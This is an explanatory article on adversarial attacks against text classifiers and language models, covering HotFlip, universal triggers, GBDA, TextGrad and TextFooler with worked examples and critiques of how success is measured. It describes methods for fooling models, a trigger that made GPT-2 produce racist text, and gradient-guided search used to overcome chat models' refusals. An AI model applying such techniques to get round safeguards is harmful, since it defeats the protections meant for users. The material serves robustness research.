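# Adversarial attacks on language models' text input, and what they show about real linguistic variation

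## What is an adversarial example in text?

An adversarial example in text is a passage that someone has altered so that a language model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier, built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An attack program then replaced "perfect" with "spotless". Any reader would still call the review positive, but the classifier labelled it negative with 100% confidence.

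The swap is called the perturbation, and the procedure that finds it is called an adversarial attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition of an adversarial example that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it is based on an original. Most work on text uses the narrower definition because researchers can then compare the altered version with an original whose label is known.

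Engineers run adversarial attacks to test spam filters and similar systems. Researchers also use the results to measure a model's general robustness. This use is harder to defend, because real users misspell, abbreviate and write in dialect for reasons unrelated to fooling a model.

### The model as a function

A model is a function F that takes a text x and returns an answer. For a classifier, the answer is a label from a short list, usually with a confidence for each label. The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given text. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so the loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

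To turn text into numbers that a neural network can process, software first splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an entry in a fixed dictionary, and the model represents it with a vector of numbers called an embedding. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier that had a dictionary of 10,000 common words and used 128 numbers for each word, so a five-word sentence entered the model as 640 numbers.

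The gradient is the list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each part of the input changes. For that sentence it has 640 entries. Training also uses gradients, but to lower the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that hold what it has learned. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

### From pixels to words

Images make the idea easier to state. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples", treated an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

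minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They could solve this only approximately, but they found a suitable change for every image they tried, and the original and changed images were hard to tell apart by eye. Definitions for images still require the change to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input a very short distance from a real one.

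*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. For an image of 150,000 values, with ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01, the total rises by 10.5. In one of the paper's demonstrations, 0.007 matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the same method to work, with the gradient in place of the weights.

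A sentence gives an attacker only a few dozen places to make a change, and the smallest change possible at each is a different character or word. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that people notice small changes to text and that such changes can alter its meaning. Deleting a "not" may reverse the meaning of a review, whereas altering single pixels in a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of another animal.

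Because embeddings consist of continuous numbers, an attacker can compute the gradient and change the embedding of "perfect" by a tiny amount, but the resulting point will almost never be the embedding of another word. Papernot and colleagues therefore chose the dictionary word that lay closest to the direction given by the gradient. By changing about 9 words in reviews of about 71 words, they made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 reviews in its training set. In one review, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the program replaced "I" with "Excellent". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but nobody would write the sentence that way. Papernot and colleagues left the problem of keeping sentences grammatical to future work.

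TextAttack's software guide *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing) concludes that two texts are truly indistinguishable only if they are identical. This is true of the characters in the file and nearly true of what people see. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, list some exceptions, including invisible characters and pairs of characters that look alike on screen. These exploit the way computers encode writing and have little to do with language. Other attacks produce text that is only similar to the original, either by altering a few characters so that it looks much the same or by using synonyms or paraphrases so that it means much the same.

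### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, builds 16 published attacks from interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints and a search method.

What counts as a model failure depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. Attacks on translation systems can target a single word of the output. Roth and colleagues describe one that changed "100F" to "102F" in an English plea for help, and the German translation then gave the temperature as 22C.

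The allowed changes might be letter swaps, neighbouring-key typos, thesaurus synonyms, or words with nearby embeddings. A 19-word sentence with ten candidate replacements for each word has 11¹⁹ versions, about 6 × 10¹⁹. No program can try them all, so a search method picks which ones to try. Many attacks first rank the words by how much each affects the model's answer, then work down the list, keeping the most damaging replacement at each step.

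The goal of TextFooler, the attack that produced "spotless", is to cause any wrong label. It replaces words with their neighbours in a set of embeddings, chosen because they place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Its constraints require the new word to be near the old one in the embeddings and to be the same part of speech, and a second model must rate the two sentences as similar. It searches by ranking the words. DeepWordBug, another attack in the library, searches in the same way but edits characters and limits the number of edits.

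*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts constraints into four kinds and illustrates a violation of each by altering a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | A version that breaks it | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The sentence means something else |
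| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb form is wrong |
| Overlap with the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Not arousing suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" is out of place in Shakespeare |

Overlap between two texts is the easiest kind of similarity to compute. Levenshtein distance, a common measure, is the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so "film" and "films" are at distance 1. To compare meaning, programs usually measure the angle between the two sentences' embeddings.

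Whether a text meets the constraint on suspicion depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that goes unnoticed in a small child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. Similarly, "gonna" is out of place in a sonnet but ordinary in a text message.

An attack must produce valid text, which means people must still give the altered text its original label. Preserving meaning is a stand-in for validity, because a text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label. But if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the correct label. Naturalness is a separate property. A text is natural if people take it for human writing. Programs check constraints automatically during the search, but attacks often break the constraints they are supposed to meet.

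Few real attackers need to satisfy all four. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, however, needs the text to stay grammatical.

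### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, which suits worst-case tests. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts to the model and read its output. In the score-based version, the output includes the model's confidence in each answer, so if a trial replacement lowers "positive" from 99% to 70%, the attacker can tell that it helped. In the decision-based version, the output is only the final label, so most trials provide little information because the label stays "positive" until it flips.

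*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) also describes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows roughly what kind of model is in use but not its parameters. The attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and try the results on the real target. This often works, because examples that fool one model tend to fool others. Biggio and Roli also object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Anyone attacking a spam filter, for example, knows that it sorts email and that the words in a message probably matter.

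### Measuring success

Two figures summarise most experiments. Attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy once every successful perturbation has been applied.

TextAttack describes a run of DeepWordBug against a film-review classifier on 200 texts. Before the attack, the classifier labeled 157 of them correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The program skipped the other 43 because the classifier had already got them wrong. It found adversarial examples for 128 of the 157 and failed on the remaining 29.

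- Attack success rate: 128 / 157 = 81.5%
- After-attack accuracy: 29 / 200 = 14.5%

The second figure is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed, 0.785 × 0.185. It reflects both ordinary mistakes and vulnerability to attack, so a poor classifier can score low without being especially easy to fool. The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words on average, or about three in a typical 19-word review, and each needed about 33 queries to the model. Neither percentage includes human judgement of the altered texts. A program counts a success whenever the label flips and the automatic constraints hold, so looser constraints will raise the success rate even if the search is no better.

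### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were altering text to fool classifiers before researchers had a name for it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Their filter adds up the evidence for and against spam from a message's features, such as its words. Each change to the message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through, and gives up if that penalty exceeds the gain. They assumed that the spammer knows all the filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who must work out the filter's behaviour for themselves.

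Those early filters were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack the detector's designers could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. The designers credited the model's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear models. Biggio, Roli and others then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the classifiers' gradients. The detector's designers later used the gradient method to evade similar detectors.

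Szegedy and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks independently, also in 2013, while trying to understand what image networks had learned. Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster method the next year, and Papernot and colleagues applied the approach to a neural text model in 2016. Zhang and colleagues date the first attacks on neural text models to Jia and Liang's 2017 work on question answering.

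### Noise, attacks and variation

How a change to a text came about affects what a model's failure means. One of the film reviews that Morris and colleagues used reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A program that adds random noise, without using the model, might turn it into "Skip teh film and buy the philip glass soundtrakc cd." An attack changed "film" to "films", and a BERT classifier that had classified the review as negative then classified it as positive. This edit looks less suspicious than the typing errors, but the attack program kept it because it changed the classifier's output.

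Linguistic variation is the systematic way people express the same thing differently depending on their dialect, register, first language or situation. A speaker of one of the many English dialects that use double negatives might write, "Ain't no point seeing the film, just get the Philip Glass soundtrack." That version changes most of the sentence, but its writer isn't trying to fool the classifier.

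Random noise affects a model far less than an adversarial change of the same size. In the linear example above, an attacker who picks every direction to suit the weights shifts the total by 10.5. If every weight has size 0.01 and the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. Experiments on handwritten digits also show this difference. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise about 16 times as strong as their adversarial changes, enough to make the digits hard for people to read. The classifier still got 51% of the noisy digits right, but none of the adversarial ones.

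Training with random noise does not prepare a model for attacks either. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained normally misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Adding random noise during training left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

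Text shows a similar gap. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 test against the author's own spam filter. Adding random words to spam messages got 0.04% of them delivered. Graham-Cumming then put a hidden image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and used a second filter to learn which words had helped. After 10,000 messages to one user, this method found a small set of words that could get spam through.

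The same string can belong to more than one of these categories. Roth and colleagues list "acheive" among the changes that attack programs make, but people also write "acheive" every day. The program tries one misspelling after another and keeps whichever makes the model fail, so its success rate reflects the worst misspelling available rather than the usual one. Dialect differs from both attacks and typos because its features occur together. Someone who writes "ain't no point" is likely to use other features of the same dialect in the next sentence. A spellchecker that corrects "soundtrakc" will leave that grammar unchanged.

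## How do attacks use a model's gradients to choose what to change?

A gradient gives the effect of very small changes to numbers, but an attack on text has to swap whole characters or words. Papernot and colleagues moved along the gradient and took the nearest dictionary word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) instead used the gradient to score every possible replacement.

HotFlip attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One story reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its centenary "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier labelled it World with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled the story Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

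### Scoring every replacement at once

HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. With an alphabet of only a, b and c, the letter a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1). The text "ca" is then six numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each of them, including the zeros.

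Replacing a with b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If the loss J kept changing at the rate given by the gradient, it would rise by

estimated rise = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for a and b at that position. The attacker needs one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. After that, ranking every flip at every position takes only subtraction.

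Suppose the gradient for "ca" is (0.2, 0.9, −0.1) at the first position and (0.5, 0.1, 1.1) at the second. Four flips are possible. The last column gives the rise an attacker would find by running the model on each altered text. All the numbers are invented.

| Flip | New text | Estimated rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, c to a | aa | 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First letter, c to b | ba | 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0 | 0.6 |
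| Second letter, a to b | cb | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Second letter, a to c | cc | 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.9 |

HotFlip would change "ca" to "ba", although "cc" raises the loss more. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the original text, and swapping a letter moves far from that point, so an estimate based on the gradient can be wrong. The loss may climb steeply at first from c to b and then level off, while from a to c it may climb slowly at first and then steepen. Attacks on images can keep this error small by taking tiny steps, but an attack on text has to replace a whole letter at once.

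*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how inaccurate the gradient's estimate is when the target is a neural search system. The token that the gradient ranked first was the best replacement only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Many later attacks therefore use the gradient only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate. The usual method shortlists 150 tokens for one random position. Su and colleagues instead shortlisted the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, which raised the success rate against one search system by 15 percentage points on one set of questions and 17 on another.

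A model can also be altered so that its gradients mislead an attacker. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier whose gradients were made to point to the first word of each text. HotFlip changed the original classifier's prediction on 31.7% of the texts with a single replacement. On the altered classifier, it usually replaced the first word first, and needed two replacements to change the prediction on a similar share of texts. The failure of a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

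Researchers still use HotFlip's estimate, both for attacks and for other purposes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written-out reasoning to find the token replacements that would most hinder another model trained on that text.

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

Inserting a letter shifts the later letters right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as several flips. To turn "cat" into "chat", it changes the second character from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a" and the fourth from a blank to "t". A deletion works the same way, with the letters moving left. HotFlip adds up the estimated rises in the model's loss and divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. Without the division, an insertion or deletion near the start of a long word could outscore a single flip because it moves more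 letters.

One edit is often not enough, and each edit changes the gradient. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each edit and uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising sequences of edits at each step and extends each of them. For r edits, this takes about b × r forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Running the model on every candidate would take about b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For a story of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam of 10 and 20 edits, that is 2.8 million forward passes, while HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

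### HotFlip's results on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset with 7,600 test stories. They allowed an edit only if the resulting string was not in the classifier's vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". This rule helps preserve meaning, but it also excludes slips that people often make, such as "then" for "than".

Using flips alone, HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the stories it attacked. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, it could also insert and delete characters, changing up to 10% of the text. It changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story, to make the model give a wrong answer with at least 50% confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required 90% confidence in the wrong answer, HotFlip still succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. Random character changes were much less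 effective.

The edits had little effect on human accuracy. Crowd workers labelled 300 original stories and 300 altered stories that had fooled the classifier. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered stories.

The classifier was fragile because it builds an embedding for any string from its characters, even if it has never seen that string. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest embeddings were forms of "moral" and "coral". Removing the first letter of "lowered" produced a string whose embedding was closest to that of "powered". Some of the altered words, such as "actr" for "actor", are plausible typing errors, but HotFlip does not favor these over implausible ones such as "pas!t" for "past".

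Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the classifier in three other ways and attacked each version again.

| Training | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.16% |
| With random character changes added | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's adversarial examples added | 69.32% |

Random changes gave little protection, as with the handwritten digits that Goodfellow and colleagues studied. Adversarial training helped much more, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. One reason is that the training examples came from a weaker attack. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per training story and applied all the top-ranked flips at once, whereas the test-time attack used beam search.

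HotFlip can also replace whole words, using a one-hot vector with an entry for each word in the vocabulary. Readers can usually still understand a misspelled word, but changing "good" to "bad" reverses a review, so Ebrahimi and colleagues set strict constraints. The two words had to be the same part of speech and have very similar embeddings, and the attack could not replace common function words or swap one form of a word for another. Against a classifier of film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, or 2% of the test items that the classifier had labelled correctly. One negative review said that "Enigma" was "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level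 models.

### One phrase for every input

*White-to-Black* (2019) criticises HotFlip because nothing it learns from attacking one text carries over to the next. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a single sequence of tokens, called a universal trigger, that causes errors on almost any input. Once someone has found a trigger, other people can use it without access to the model's parameters.

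The search looks for the trigger t that minimises the average of

L(ỹ, f(t; x))

over many texts x. Here f(t; x) is the model's answer when t stands in front of x, ỹ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and L is the loss measured against that label. A three-word trigger starts as "the the the". The program puts it in front of a batch of texts and averages the gradients over the batch. It then uses HotFlip's estimate to list the most promising replacements for each word, tries them on the batch, keeps the best and repeats. Wallace and colleagues also tried the nearest-word method of Papernot and colleagues, but it made slower progress.

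The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a film-review classifier. Putting these words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had banned words that express sentiment, since a trigger such as "amazing" would change the review's meaning. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

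The effect was larger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, makes the second, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is performing". Wallace and colleagues report that adding one word to the front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from an average of 89.94% across three models to 0.55%. With "nobody" as the trigger, one of the models labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The search had used the gradients of only two of the models, but the third did just as badly.

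This result overstates how often the models were wrong. "Nobody a man is performing" is ungrammatical, but a reader who tried to make sense of it might well call it a contradiction. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) reports the same problem in attacks on a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Of the 18 strongest triggers, 8 were negative words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which can make a supported claim false.

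Atanasova and colleagues then added a second term to the search, which penalised triggers that changed the claim's meaning according to a separate model. Only one of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negative word, and the attack was much weaker. Without triggers, the fact-checking model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.94 on supported claims. Triggers meant to make the model answer "refuted" cut this to 0.06 in the original search, but only to 0.70 with the penalty.

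### Shortcuts in the data

The triggers were more informative about the data on which the models had trained. Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses, and an easy way to contradict a caption about people in a park is to write that nobody is there. To test whether the models relied on such habits, Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

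PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The ratio compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, about 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the actual figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is about 1.

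"Nobody" had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with contradiction of any word in the dataset, and most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for the labels they produced. Wallace and colleagues then chose triggers by PMI alone, without gradients. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. The models had learned that certain words in the hypothesis tend to go with certain labels, regardless of the premise. This also matters for ordinary users, who can write "nobody" in a true statement.

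Triggers for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, revealed a different shortcut. Wallace and colleagues surrounded the phrase "new york" with words chosen by the search and put the result in front of each paragraph. The model under attack then answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions, compared with 16.9% when the phrase was added alone. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" while keeping the surrounding words raised the rate to 49.2%. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to "where?", the attack succeeded every time. The model picked out text that resembled a place in a suitable setting and made little use of the rest of the question. Triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the bare answer, so PMI explained less here.

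Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A meaningless string of six tokens led it to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. Other researchers later used gradient-guided token search to overcome chat models' refusals.

### Triggers that read more naturally

Strings such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to filter out because their words are rare. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that the words in this string appear 14 times on average in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 times for the words in ordinary reviews. They searched for more natural triggers using a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their attack uses gradients to adjust the numbers, so the network still generates every candidate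 phrase. Limiting how far the numbers can move from their starting point keeps the phrases reasonably fluent.

One trigger from the newer method, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. An eight-word trigger from the older method cut it to 16%. People judged 44% of the texts with the newer triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

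A fluent trigger can still be invalid if it changes the correct label. On SNLI, Song and colleagues reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to zero by starting the hypothesis with "some black women taking the photo last month". Few premises in the dataset would support that statement, so "entailment" is probably no longer the right label. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) filtered candidates by grammar and fluency but did not ban sentiment words, and their examples include "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Their best triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, but someone who reads those three words before a review might also call it negative. Adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy to 38%.

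Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a new claim from a piece of evidence and a list of their trigger words. One of its claims, about the winner of the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize", which the evidence supports. The fact-checking model scored 0.87 on the original claims and 0.64 on claims made from the meaning-preserving triggers.

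A more recent trigger is a natural sentence that doesn't change the correct answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline of language models, with no gradients, to find irrelevant sentences to add to maths problems. They developed the sentences on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and tried them on stronger models that reason step by step, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1. According to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Real users also add irrelevant remarks to their questions, so this trigger is closer to everyday use than "zoning tapping fiennes".

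### Searching over probabilities instead of words

HotFlip estimates the effect of one replacement at a time, while GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) adjusts all the words together. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA to attack transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and GPT-2. The attack gives every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary and uses gradients to change those probabilities.

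The probabilities come from a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position and a column for each token. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and every other token has 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

Drawing a definite token from these probabilities would block the gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same token selected. GBDA avoids this with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random draw. It adds random noise g to each score, divides by a number T called the temperature and applies the softmax again:

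π̃(i, j) = exp((Θ(i, j) + g(i, j)) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θ(i, v) + g(i, v)) / T).

Here i is the position, j is the token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as in a real draw, but the weights still change smoothly with the scores. The model receives a weighted average of embeddings, for example 0.9 times the embedding of "perfect" plus 0.1 times that of "spotless".

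GBDA then adjusts Θ to minimise

E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ₁ × NLL(π̃) + λ₂ × ρ(x, π̃),

averaged over repeated draws. The first term, ℓ, rewards a wrong answer. It is the model's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label, plus a safety margin κ, and it counts as zero once it would be negative. The attack therefore stops pushing on this term when a wrong label is ahead by κ.

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, penalises low fluency. It grows as the tokens become less probable under a separate language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The last term, ρ, penalises changes of meaning. It is 1 minus the BERTScore, which measures similarity by matching each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text. BERTScore uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding words and gives more weight to rare words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each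 penalty counts.

After 100 rounds of adjustment, GBDA draws real tokens from the final probabilities until a draw fools the model, up to 100 draws. It reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, and a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.8% to 2.9%.

The probabilities are also useful when the attacker cannot see the target model's parameters. Guo and colleagues optimised them on GPT-2, then tested up to 1,000 texts sampled from them on a separate BERT classifier, using only its final labels. The classifier's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries per story. TextFooler, which also uses the model's confidence, reduced it to 12.6% with 357 queries.

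Without the fluency penalty, the attack can produce garbled text. When it altered a story about the European Union headlined "Turkey a step closer to Brussels", it produced fragments such as "accessrage negotiations". Turning the penalty on kept the text readable, but the attack changed the talks with Turkey to talks with Barcelona.

The penalties on meaning and fluency are also soft, so the attack can make a change that raises them if it produces a wrong answer. One of the successful attacks that Guo and colleagues list has the premise "You're the Desert Ghost" and the original hypothesis "You're a living desert camel". The attack changed "camel" to "animal", and the label changed from contradiction to entailment. But using a more general word can also change the right answer. In another pair, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value", which removes the negation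 on which the original label depended.

GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a language model that splits text into the same tokens as the target model. About 2% of the tokens in its output change when the output is converted to ordinary text and back. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues accounted for this by measuring accuracy after the conversion.

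### Choosing where and what together

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also adjusts probabilities but chooses from fewer replacements. A language model first proposes a short list of suitable candidates for each position. TextGrad then adjusts the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each candidate there. It also sets a hard limit on the number of changes, whereas GBDA can alter any token.

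At each step, TextGrad draws 20 sets of definite choices from these probabilities and averages the gradients for the resulting texts. The model therefore receives real tokens throughout the search, whereas GBDA gives it blends of embeddings. TextGrad uses a similar loss to encourage wrong answers but without the safety margin, so once the label has flipped, further adjustments go towards making the text fluent.

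Hou and colleagues compared several attacks on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Each attack could change at most 25% of the words in a review, except GBDA, which has no hard limit.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.07% |
| TextFooler | 82.84% |
| GBDA | 85.70% |
| TextGrad | 93.51% |

TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per example, and GBDA took 11.44. Part of TextGrad's advantage in success rate comes from random draws and repeated attempts, without which it succeeded 78.30% of the time. Hou and colleagues also used TextGrad for adversarial training, which raised a BERT classifier's accuracy under TextGrad's attack from 6% to 51% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews.

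HotFlip's 56% success rate here is far above the 2% that Ebrahimi and colleagues found at word level. The two experiments used different classifiers and very different rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted examples with one or two replacements, whereas Hou and colleagues allowed a quarter of the words to change and took candidate replacements from a language model. When at most 5% of the words could change, HotFlip succeeded on 9% of the reviews and TextGrad on 32%.

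Hou and colleagues also asked four people to label 100 of TextGrad's successful examples as positive or negative, without showing them the original labels. On average, the annotators gave only 43.5% of the altered reviews their original label, so they agreed with the "fooled" classifier slightly more often than with the original label. Guessing would have matched the original label about 50% of the time. If the same share held for all of TextGrad's successes, its rate of valid successes would be about 41%, not 93.5%.

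These attacks all need gradients from the target or a similar model. Companies that offer a model only through an online service do not usually release its parameters. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes recent research on text attacks as focused on black-box methods.

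## How do attacks work when only the model's outputs are visible?

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still find out which words matter by deleting them one at a time and sending each shortened text to the model. TextFooler, the attack that changed "perfect" to "spotless", starts this way. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for the score-based setting.

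### TextFooler step by step

The importance of a word w is the drop in confidence when the program deletes it:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

where X is the text and F is the model's confidence in the right label. If the deletion flips the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves the word up the ranking. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

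The program works down the ranking and does the following for each word:

1. It lists up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in its synonym embeddings. Each neighbour must have a cosine similarity to the word above 0.7, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.
2. It removes neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and discards those that make the sentence's embedding too different from the original's.
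4. It sends the surviving versions to the model. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A warm and funny film" positive with 96% confidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
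|---|---|---|
| funny | 58% | 0.38 |
| warm | 80% | 0.16 |
| film | 95% | 0.01 |

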